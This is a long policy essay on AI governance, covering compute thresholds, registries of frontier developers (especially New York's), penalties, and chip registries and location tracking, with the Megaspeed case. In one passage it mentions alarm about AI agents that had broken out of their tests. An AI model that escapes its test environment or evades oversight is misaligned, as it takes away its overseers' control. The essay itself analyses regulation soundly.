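The European Commission counts the tokens, including discarded ones, unless the data is publicly accessible. It doesn't count the teacher model's own training. Under that rule, the student model is just over the threshold, and would have stayed below it if the developer had discarded slightly fewer tokens.

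*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting the teacher's compute too. It also recommends that developers count discarded branches of their work and repeated calculations, because they could otherwise keep much of the development process out of the total. The Commission excludes failed experiments whose results nobody uses, and calculations repeated to save memory. But if one teacher had ten students, counting the teacher would add its 3.6 × 10^25 operations to each student's total, and even a student small enough to run on a phone would exceed the EU's threshold.

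### Internal models and computing after training

Some models are used only inside the company that built them. The Commission treats an internal model as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps the company's own researchers might meet neither condition. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not they release it. A list of developers would be unlikely to omit the company behind an unreleased model, such as the one in OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test.

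Companies also use growing amounts of computing to run models after training. A model often does better when it can work on a problem for longer or try it many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the main compute thresholds do not count this computing. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by doing far more computing for each answer. Two customers could then get very different abilities from the same registered model, depending on how much they spend.

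The computing used to run trained models is hard to register because it consists of a huge number of separate requests with no common start or end. A registry of machines would at least include the chips that do it. The distinction between training and use could also disappear if models keep learning while people use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that counting all of that computing as training would make a training-compute threshold extremely broad.

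### Thresholds that go out of date

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, frontier training compute doubles about every six months. That is a tenfold increase in roughly 20 months, so a threshold set at the level of today's largest models would soon cover many models far from the frontier. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

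A few hundred entries would be easy to store, but developers whose models cross the EU's threshold take on costly duties, such as testing for serious risks, and officials have limited time to check the results.

Thresholds can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional article, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, adds that developers have good reason to use less compute even without regulation, because compute costs money.

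In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. These exceptions should correct some of the threshold's mistakes, but they make coverage harder to measure. Auditors of American clinical trials relied on criteria tied to registry fields, but outsiders would find it hard to reproduce a case-by-case judgement about capability.

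Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as an initial filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls thresholds one of the best current options, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them as a way to limit the burden of regulation. These arguments are stronger for a registry than for a licence, because a registry only requires a developer caught by mistake to file a form.

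The alternative is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That definition keeps up as models improve and would be more likely to include a model like o1-mini. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer can't use performance to decide in advance whether to register a training run.

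### The case for regulating companies

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House's science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to large developers as companies. That would avoid many of these questions, because it would no longer matter legally where one model ended and another began. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer might have to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it found in its models, and to report major decisions in between, whether it called them a new model, an update or a change to the surrounding software.

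They compare AI with banking. Regulators often supervise a bank as a whole because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Approving each product works better for medicines, because what the maker does after a medicine leaves the factory usually doesn't make it more dangerous. An AI developer could fail in ways that aren't specific to any one model, such as by not guarding a valuable algorithm from foreign spies or by hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems.

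One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious. They concede that if smaller companies eventually build dangerous models too, regulating large developers might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

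Spending is also hard to measure. A company may use the same chips for research and for serving customers, and would have to decide how to divide the cost. Outsiders could rarely check the result, because private companies don't usually publish such detailed accounts. Revenue, which New York uses, is easier to check but misses a company that has raised billions of dollars and hasn't sold anything yet. Still, a developer's total budget is probably a steadier guide than the size of any one training run, since a company that learns to train more cheaply can spend the savings on more training.

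New York combines the two approaches by defining a large developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Measuring compute still causes some of the same problems, but less often. Once a company has clearly trained one such model, its place on the list doesn't depend on whether its next release counts as a new model.

The developer is therefore the best unit for deciding who must file and for measuring coverage. Customers and safety researchers would still need entries for individual models and versions, which the registry could list under each developer, with training compute as one of the fields. Machines belong in a separate registry, because developers often rent their chips and the owner is the one who knows where they are.

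## Registries of frontier developers and models

In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They pointed out that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and wanted each country to start by finding out who was training the largest models. New York enacted its registry of frontier developers in March 2026.

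### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 plan by Hadfield and colleagues would require developers to register any model around or slightly above the level of GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model or the data. In the United States, a secure office in an existing department, such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, would run the registry. Hadfield and colleagues thought the government might be able to start the registry under existing laws.

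McKernon and colleagues worked the idea out in detail a year later. Hadfield was one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the report, so the two proposals don't count as independent support for each other. In the 2024 version, a developer would register each model before releasing it and report:

- who the developer is, and whether anyone can download the model
- the number of parameters, a rough description of the model's design, and the hardware
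- the compute used in training, including later training
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- how the developer protects the model from theft
- the results of the developer's own tests
- what the model is for, and how the developer monitors it after release.

The developer would confirm or correct its entries twice a year. To limit the work, it could group related models into a family and maintain entries only for the models that lead the family on some measure, such as size or compute.

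McKernon and colleagues call this registry minimal because developers already have most of the information. That is true of the number of parameters and the hardware. Test results and the origin of training data would be harder to report, since a developer has to decide how to summarise them and its lawyers will want to review the summary. Sponsors of clinical trials registered in large numbers but were slow to post results, and AI developers might well file the easy fields on time but give little detail on test results.

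McKernon and colleagues propose keeping the registry inside a government agency. They mention two cases where outsourcing went badly: the credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. They also want officials to learn about AI by running the registry themselves.

### Making customers check

Both proposals rely on gatekeepers more than on fines. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration. They would also let the registry's keeper remove a developer for inadequate or deceptive filing, which would make that developer's models illegal to use.

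To let customers check that a model is registered, McKernon and colleagues propose listing its identifier in a public, searchable part of the registry and giving the developer a digital certificate, much like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. Businesses that used an unregistered model would face fines, perhaps starting 6 to 12 months after the registry opened. Precedents include the requirements that banks verify their customers' identities and that pharmacies confirm prescriptions come from licensed practitioners.

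Those gatekeepers are professionals whom regulators already supervise. The brokers who turned away clients without a Legal Entity Identifier were also supervised, and that system had only about 10,000 investment firms. A ban on using unregistered models would apply to every business with a chatbot subscription. McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting individual users would waste public money, and expect the pressure to come from makers of phones, search engines and other software. It might be simpler to put the duty only on those companies, cloud providers and government purchasing offices.

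The penalty could also be too severe to enforce. If a leading developer forgot its twice-yearly confirmation and its certificate expired, thousands of hospitals, banks and software firms would have to stop using the model or break the law. European regulators relaxed the identifier rule just before it took effect, when much less was at stake. The registry's keeper would need smaller steps to take first, such as a public warning and a fine.

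Hadfield and colleagues also argue that registration separates honest developers from those who deserve a closer look. This works only if the registry's operator can tell which developers are missing, and if those developers had bad motives for not registering. Some clinical trial sponsors who missed deadlines had apparently just forgotten. There are only a handful of frontier developers, though, so an official could call each one that hadn't registered and find out why.

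### Duties in the United States, China and the EU

The 2023 US executive order came closest to these proposals. It required developers to tell the federal government about any model they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. Developers also had to report how they protected the training process, who owned the model weights, how they secured those weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. No model had reached the threshold by September 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues.

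The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly timetable for these reports that same month. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting duty ended before it had much of a record. Unlike the duties in most later schemes, it began when a developer planned a large training run, so officials could have learned about a model that its developer never meant to release.

China's registry began with the algorithms that choose what people see online. Under rules from 2021, a provider whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to file its name, its field of application and a self-assessment within 10 days of launch. Rules from 2023 extended the registry to generative AI. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to undergo a security assessment as well as file. In practice, officials test the chatbot and then accept the filing before the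 company launches it, so the scheme is closer to a licence than to a registry in Friedman's sense.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Companies clearly file when they must do so to launch. But the count includes only accepted filings, so it doesn't show how many companies officials turned away or how many launched without permission. It is also a poor guide to frontier AI, because many of the services are small and companies don't need to file for models they use only internally. McKernon and colleagues judge that the registry's main purpose is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion.

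One of the two lists in the EU's 2024 AI Act covers models with systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold for this category, or of learning that it will. The Commission publishes the list but can leave out trade secrets. Hadfield and colleagues had criticised an earlier draft that would have put details of such models in a public database, and the final act is closer to what they wanted.

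The second list is a database of high-risk AI systems, which are used in fields such as education, policing and critical infrastructure. McKernon and colleagues regard it as mainly a contact directory, with the real safety duties elsewhere in the act. The act's original 2024 text also required providers to register systems in these fields that they had judged not to be high-risk. American agencies could drop the "high-impact" label from a system without outsiders noticing at first, and registry entries like these would make such decisions easier to find.

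| | Trigger | What the registrant files | Why it would file | Who checks | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 to 2025 | Training or planning a model above 10^26 operations | Security measures, ownership of weights, test results | A federal order | Nobody independently verified the compute | Federal officials |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Provider, purpose, security assessment | It can't lawfully launch otherwise | Officials, who test the service | Officials, with a public list of services |
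| EU, largest models | Reaching 10^25 operations, or expecting to | Notice that the model qualifies, with supporting information | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission | The Commission, with a public list of models |
| EU, high-risk systems | Selling a high-risk system, or using one in a public body | Contacts and basic facts about the system | Fines | Mostly self-declared | The public, except for areas such as policing |
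| New York | Being a large developer with a frontier model in the state | Names, offices, owners and contacts | $1,000 a day, and a ban on operating | The state office | The office, with a public list of developers |

Of the schemes in the table, China's has the strongest incentive and gives officials the most power to refuse, while New York's has the shortest entry.

### What New York asks for

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) is the text of section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give:

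1. The developer's identity and every name it does business under.
2. The address of its main place of business and of each office in New York.
3. Its owners. A privately held company lists everyone who holds at least 5%, and everyone who held that much in the past five years. If the company or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, it lists only those who hold 50% or more of the developer.
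4. Three people whom the office can contact, in order.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a fact in it changes materially or the frontier model changes hands.

None of these fields covers a model's name or how much compute went into it. The renewal rule is slightly odd, because a change in a model's ownership triggers a new statement that need not name the model. However, the statement must also include anything else the office requires, so officials could add a list of models without new legislation.

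The ownership field is stricter than FinCEN's former federal rule for American companies, which started at 25% ownership. The lighter rule for listed companies makes some sense, since US securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's shares to identify themselves publicly. Private AI companies have no such public record, and the office will have trouble checking what they report now that FinCEN's database no longer covers American companies.

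The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. The section doesn't specify whether the list will include owners' names from the filings. Even a bare list would be useful, because anyone could compare it with Epoch AI's data and ask why a company was missing.

Officials will also be able to use the registry to keep track of other filings. Under the same act, as the New York State Legislature amended it in 2026, a large developer must send the office a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. If the office knows who the large developers are, it can notice when a summary is missing. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report with anonymous totals of safety incidents.

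The office, part of the Department of Financial Services, is new and small. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported on 21 September that its deputy director would be Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. The registration portal opened on 10 November. According to EconoTimes, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act a week later and was still hiring for it.

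The state may eventually be able to check some of what developers say about safety. Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, reported that a new state centre would test frontier AI systems independently, with the help of a $30 million donation from the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others. The announcement came on the day the portal opened. The centre would be more useful for checking risk summaries than registry entries, because testing a model won't show who owns its developer.

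Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register. A week after the portal opened, EconoTimes gave no count of registrations. A low number now wouldn't mean much, because developers may wait until the deadline, as many trial sponsors and Dutch ministries did with their own registries.

### What a missing registration would cost

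A developer that fails to register in New York faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is 0.073% of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million and 0.0018% for one with $20 billion. McKernon and colleagues recommended fines as a percentage of turnover for this reason. They cite Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty for marketing drugs for unapproved uses, which was 4.6% of the company's annual turnover.

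News reports on the portal mention much larger fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those fines come from a different section of the act, which lets the attorney general sue a large developer that fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" the act requires. A disclosure statement could count as such a document, but a developer's lawyers could dispute this because section 1428 refers to filing the statement and sets a separate penalty. If the attorney general won, a year without registering could cost $1.365 million, still under 0.3% of revenue for a developer at the revenue floor.

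Filing also costs money, because registrants share the cost of running the office. Suppose the office costs $7 million a year and seven registrants split it equally. A developer that doesn't file saves $1 million, but if the office catches it, it owes that $1 million plus another $365,000. Leaving other costs aside, filing is cheaper on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 73% (1 divided by 1.365). A small, obscure firm might take that gamble every year, but a famous AI company with half a billion dollars in revenue is almost certain to be noticed.

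Sharing the costs could also give registrants a reason to report developers that haven't registered. In the same example, if one of the seven stayed out, the other six would each pay about $167,000 more. The act calls for pro rata shares but doesn't specify whether the department should divide the costs by revenue, by number of models or equally, so the effect will depend on rules the department has yet to apply.

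The ban on operating without a statement probably matters more than any of these sums. A company at the revenue floor that earned 4% of its revenue in New York would lose $20 million a year if it had to leave the state, about 55 times a year of daily fines. Section 1428 provides only for money penalties, but section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets New York's attorney general ask a court to stop any business from persistently breaking the law. The attorney general has not yet tried this against an AI developer that failed to register.

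Customers may also add some pressure. Large contracts often require the supplier to promise that it complies with the law, and a developer without a statement couldn't honestly do so. The Department of Financial Services supervises many of the banks and insurers that buy AI services, so a developer that wants their business has a reason to stay on good terms with the department. Jones Walker, a law firm, says the department has a reputation for enforcing cybersecurity rules aggressively.

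Filing is a modest burden for most developers, because the form is short and they already know the answers. A private company might dislike naming its investors, particularly past ones, but that reveals much less than sharing training plans, which a rival would want to see. The well-known American developers will therefore very probably register. Keeping the filing current is harder, because private AI companies raise money often and a new 5% owner would probably count as a material change. The law does require a current statement, whereas Europe's trading rules let clients keep using a lapsed identifier.

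### California, Illinois and the federal government

California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's starts in 2027. Neither law includes a registry among its main duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and define catastrophic risk the same way. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the final version of New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March, still differs markedly from California's in other ways. New York's registry is one of the clearest differences.

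California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and fires, receives incident reports from developers but has no list of which developers must send them. New York's published list could supply one, since the two states' laws use the same compute threshold and revenue floor. Californian officials could look up which companies had acknowledged in New York that they were large frontier developers, then check that each had met its duties in California. This check would still miss a developer that had registered in neither state.

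The federal government has started to review models without creating a public list of them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and its text stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) regards this as licensing in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell which developers take part or which models officials have seen.

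Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, one of the places Hadfield and colleagues suggested for their registry. They would also provide for evaluations, let the government block a dangerous model, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
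- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which makes it a licence.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these has passed, but any of them would probably need something like a registry, because a regulator that evaluates models has to know which models exist. Meanwhile, New York's law is under federal threat. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. That objection applies more to conflicting safety rules than to a registry. Fifty states could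 each ask for a developer's name and address without conflict, although the charges would add up if each state billed developers for the cost of oversight. McKernon and colleagues suggest that one government could recognise a registration made with another, which would remove most of the duplication.

### Is registration a step towards licensing?

Developers who fear that a registry will turn into a licensing scheme can point to statements by supporters of registries. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" if policymakers later want licensing. McKernon and colleagues argue against including licensing now because tests and standards for AI safety are too immature for officials to enforce with confidence, an objection that weakens as the tests improve.

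Recent events suggest that governments don't need a registry before they take stronger measures. The federal government took two models off the market in June 2026 without any public registry. Politicians have also proposed shutdown controls, which McKernon and colleagues had imagined as a later measure built on a registry. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced a bill in July 2026 that would make developers keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or fully shut down a covered system. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has made a similar proposal, and Hochul has said New York could investigate the idea. These proposals seem more likely to have come from alarm about AI agents that had broken out of their tests than from the existence of a registry.

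New York's wording still justifies some of the worry. The section gives the office no express power to refuse a complete and truthful statement, so it creates a registry in Friedman's sense. But the statement has to include all the information the office asks for, and a developer without a current statement can't operate. The office could therefore turn the form into an approval process by adding fields, such as proof that a model had passed certain tests. Lawmakers could prevent this by fixing the list of fields in the statute and making a complete statement valid on receipt, but the office would then have less room to ask for new facts, such as model names, as the technology changes.

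### Does it force companies to speak?

In the United States, a company can argue that a disclosure requirement violates the First Amendment, which restricts compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts have usually been lenient when the government requires plain facts in a commercial setting, but stricter when it asks for opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

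A company's name, address and owners are plain facts, and states have long asked companies for most of them. The compute used in a training run is also a fact, but a more sensitive one. Assessing whether a model could cause a catastrophe involves judgement, so a court might look more critically at a duty to report that assessment. The objection is therefore stronger against New York's risk reports than against its registry. It is also stronger against the long registry entry that McKernon and colleagues propose than against New York's short one.

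### Open models and foreign developers

A rule that people may use only registered models works poorly for open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights once they are published. If the developer then goes bankrupt, or the registry's keeper strikes it off for a bad filing, everyone still running the model would be breaking the law, even if the model had not changed. University groups and volunteers who release models for free also have no sales revenue to cover the cost of filing. McKernon and colleagues tie fines to turnover partly because some developers are small academic teams with little money.

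New York avoids most of these problems because its revenue floor excludes small developers, it exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, and it doesn't require customers to check anything. A large company that releases open weights has to register itself, but a student who downloads them does not. Under a stricter scheme, the registry's operator could let a company that hosts an open model register it if the original developer won't, so the model could still be used.

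The same choices make New York's law weak against developers abroad. It covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so it reaches a foreign company that sells to New Yorkers. Large Chinese technology companies easily exceed the revenue floor, although outsiders often can't tell whether a particular model passed 10^26 operations. If such a company has no office or assets in the United States, the state would struggle to collect $1,000 a day from it. If it only publishes open weights and other people run them in New York, it could also argue that it isn't operating anything there.

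The penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates such a model without a statement on file, but an American cloud company that hosts a foreign one would have a good defence. The clause covers only statements the section requires, and the section requires them only from large frontier developers. The clause also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act's definitions don't include.

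Hadfield and colleagues proposed using domestic companies as gatekeepers. A government can't easily fine a developer on another continent, but it can forbid companies at home to use the developer's unregistered model, much as the EU got foreign traders to obtain identifiers by regulating their European brokers. This would work fairly well for services sold over the internet and much less well for weights already downloaded. It would do nothing about a developer that builds a dangerous model abroad and never offers it to anyone in the country.

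## Registries of AI chips and data centres

A company that trains a dangerous model abroad and never offers it at home can escape a registry of developers, but it still needs AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that governments should focus on tracking chips rather than detecting secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow and fairly easy to monitor, whereas a covert data centre may be hard to find. Spreading a training run over many sites also makes each one less revealing.

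Proposals for chip registries vary in ambition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a plan by Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", which would combine chip registries with licences and caps on how much computing a chip can do. A simpler registry that recorded who owns each chip and where it is would still help the United States enforce its controls on chip exports.

### One chip from factory to scrapyard

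In the simpler version, each chip would get an entry at the factory and keep its identifier for life. The owner would file most of the later updates, but other firms that handle the chip could confirm them.

| Step | What the registry would record | Who besides the owner could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Identifier, type of chip, date | The factory |
| Assembly | The server that holds the chip | The server maker |
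| Sale and export | Buyer, destination, any export licence | The distributor, and customs in both countries |
| Installation | Address and date | The data centre's landlord, or an inspector |
| Resale or a move | New owner or new address | The buyer, the carrier and both landlords |
| Repair | Identifiers of the faulty chip and its replacement | The manufacturer's warranty department |
| Scrapping | Date and method of destruction | The recycler |

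Unlike the keepers of most registries, the keeper of a chip registry would know from the start how many chips should be registered, because the manufacturer knows how many it made. Chips sold before the registry opened are harder to count, because the keeper would have to ask their owners to declare them and check the answers against old sales records.

Entries would probably go out of date when chips are resold, because the seller has little reason to update them once it has been paid. One remedy is to hold the last registered owner responsible for a chip until someone else registers it. The seller would then want to record the sale promptly, and a buyer worried about stolen chips would want to check the entry before paying.

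Repairs and scrapping create opportunities for fraud. An owner could report a working chip as broken, smuggle it abroad and receive a replacement. The manufacturer can prevent this by requiring the original chip back before sending a new one. A certificate of destruction is only as reliable as the recycler that signs it, though chips are usually old and less useful for frontier training by the time they are scrapped.

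### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector can learn a lot from a small random sample. If a share m of the declared chips is missing, and the inspector picks n identifiers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − m)^n

If a company has declared 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing, an inspector who checks 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to check about 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95%. The company's size hardly affects these odds, so a check of 300 would detect a 1% shortfall just as well at a company with a million chips.

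The formula assumes that the inspector picks chips individually. Many AI servers hold eight chips, and a smuggler would normally ship whole servers. If the inspector saved time by opening 38 of these servers, they would check 304 chips but have only 38 chances to notice a missing server. With 1% of the servers gone, the chance of detecting the loss would drop from 95% to about 32%.

A chip that is missing from its registered address may have been recorded wrongly rather than smuggled. If clerical errors had put the wrong address on 0.5% of entries, a random check of 300 would have a 78% chance of including at least one of them. The registry's keeper would need to give the owner a short deadline to produce the chip, and investigate seriously only if it doesn't turn up.

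Random checks also can't find a chip that nobody declared, since its identifier isn't on the list. And a company could move its chips after passing an inspection. Scher and Thiergart suggest installing security cameras after the first count to make sure the chips stay in place. They think governments could start physical inspections immediately if data centres let the inspectors in.

### Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips

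Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that renting chips to Chinese customers this way has generally been legal. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also shipped restricted chips to China without permission, which would be illegal. Megaspeed categorically denies this.

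The US government has confirmed part of the story. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents visited the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in the statement. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화* that Commerce put Megaspeed on its export control list on 23 November 2026.

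Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald writes that when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in the figure Nvidia gave officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. A registry with an entry for each chip would have made it easy to tell whether Nvidia could not locate the chips or had undercounted its sales.

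Nvidia later announced that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without publishing how many it found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". But Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Some equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia's top lawyer stopped shipments after hearing that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of them. According to a person familiar with the call, the lawyer had earlier given a White House official a different reason,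 which was bad publicity about a Megaspeed executive.

The gap in Grunewald's account was large enough to detect with a small random check. Fifty thousand is 37% of 136,000, so checking ten randomly chosen identifiers would have found a missing chip 99% of the time. Nvidia's difficulty was access, because an inspector can't complete a random check without being able to open the boxes. A seller can ask to look inside and can stop selling, but it has no legal power to search a customer's warehouse.

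A seller also has mixed motives when it checks for smuggling. Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia, and proof of smuggling would have cost Nvidia sales and strengthened the case for tighter rules. Huang has also admitted to an affair, reportedly with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. This doesn't show that Nvidia's count was dishonest, but it is a good reason to want someone else to count the chips. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its Nvidia chips, according to the Thai news site posttoday (2026), though a firm that Megaspeed pays isn't fully independent either.

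Outsiders learned more from trade records. Citing Bloomberg's investigation, Stanciuc reports that Malaysian records show Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Nvidia's spokesman said the US Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components, but 17,544 chips seems like a large number for that purpose. The chips may have come through a reseller, which a registry's sale entries would show.

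Trade records can also miss smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched them for restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so a server labelled as something else would not be included. It says its findings are almost certainly an underestimate.

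Landlords may be the most useful source for checking where chips are. If Megaspeed had registered an address for each chip, the registry's keeper could have asked the eight data centre operators to confirm the entries, and two would apparently have objected. The keeper would also have to repeat these checks over time. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that a Malaysian landlord has ended Megaspeed's contract and given its 68.4 megawatts of power capacity to another company. Any chips there presumably had to move, so an old count of that site would be out of date.

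### Chips that report their location

Inspectors can't visit every site each week, so several proposals would check chips' locations remotely. The basic method is to send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shanghai, almost 4,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or on a slow connection. Timing replies to several servers around the world can narrow down the location.

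The check works only if the reply comes from the right chip. Each chip would therefore hold a secret key and use it to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart consider the key the main weakness, because a smuggler who extracted it could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and send the real chip to Shanghai. They concluded in 2024 that chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the check.

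That standard may be higher than an export control agency needs. Scher and Thiergart were considering a treaty between states, where a government's own engineers might attack the chips. Commercial smugglers have fewer resources, and extracting keys from thousands of chips would cut into their profits. A location check that a government could defeat might still catch much of their smuggling.

Nvidia already offers location software called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips. That shows the technology works at a useful scale, but Megaspeed alone reportedly bought more chips than that.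 According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers reportedly have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

This rule gives Nvidia much the same power over neoclouds that European brokers have over clients without a Legal Entity Identifier. Neoclouds need the best chips to stay in business, so nearly all of them will probably install the software. But Nvidia wrote the rule and could relax it, and it loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away. The rule also doesn't bind other chip companies.

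The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make this kind of duty law. As drafted, it would accept any of facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips as a way to track them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put that in writing, but Nvidia's later decision to make its own software compulsory supports Foster's account.

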